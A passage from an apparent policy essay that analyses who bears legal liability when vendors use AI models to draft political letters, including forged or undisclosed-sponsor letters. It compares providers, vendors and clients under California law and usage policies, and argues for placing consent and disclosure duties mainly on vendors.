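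She first has to find out who did it. Anthropic treats what customers send and receive as confidential unless the law or a court requires disclosure. So she would probably need a subpoena to learn which account was used to write her letter, and by then the provider might have deleted the logs.

### Who answers for each test letter

In the table, the client and the signatory reach the model only through the vendor, so only the vendor has an account that a provider can suspend. If that happens, the client loses the service but can hire another vendor.

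| Test letter | Provider's legal liability | Vendor's legal liability | Client's legal liability | Loss of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A resident's own points, drafted with AI | None | No vendor involved | No client involved | Unlikely for the resident |
| 2. A vendor's varied letters, approved by click, sponsor named | None likely | None likely | None likely, but California may require a spending report | Vendor at risk with OpenAI, probably not with Anthropic |
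| 3. The same letters, sponsor hidden | None likely | Usually none for the concealment alone | Possible under AB 1736 if it employs a lobbyist | Vendor at risk with both |
| 4. A letter in the name of someone who never agreed | Unlikely unless it knew | Likely if it added the name knowing there was no consent | Likely if it knew; possible under AB 1736 even if it did not | Vendor at risk with both |

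The entries assume that the letters' factual claims are true. AB 1736 applies only to messages about California state matters, and only from 2027.

The law and the usage policies differ most over letter 3. Both providers forbid it, but an official who receives it usually has no legal remedy. The providers' rules against it are stricter than almost any statute, so enforcing them matters more.

### Should providers have a legal duty?

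There is a good economic argument for making providers share the liability. Vendors are numerous, often small and easy to replace, while only a few companies sell the leading models. If a provider had to pay for forged letters, it could recover the money from the vendor under the indemnity, so it would have a reason to ask, before opening an account, whether the vendor could pay and how it obtained consent. Lingo's settlement after the robocall shows that a regulator can impose a similar duty on a company that carries a deceptive message without writing it.

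The comparison with Lingo is limited because a model provider does not vouch for anything in a letter, whereas Lingo had vouched for the caller ID. To check consent for every letter, the provider would have to collect the names and political opinions of millions of people who have no dealings with it, which would itself create a privacy risk.

A provider facing heavy liability might also stop supporting political work. Honest groups such as the tenants' union would then lose their drafting tool, while a forger could still use a template or an open-weight model.

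The main duty is better placed on the vendor, because it collects supporters' clicks and sends the letters. A law could require the vendor, whether or not it used AI, to confirm each supporter's agreement, keep a record of it and name the sponsor in the letter, none of which California's two laws require.

Providers could still take on a smaller duty that begins when a public office reports a disputed letter. The law could require the provider to preserve any matching logs and to suspend the vendor's account if the vendor could not produce consent records. The provider would not have to read everyone's letters or judge anyone's politics. The duty would work only if vendors also had to disclose whose model they use.
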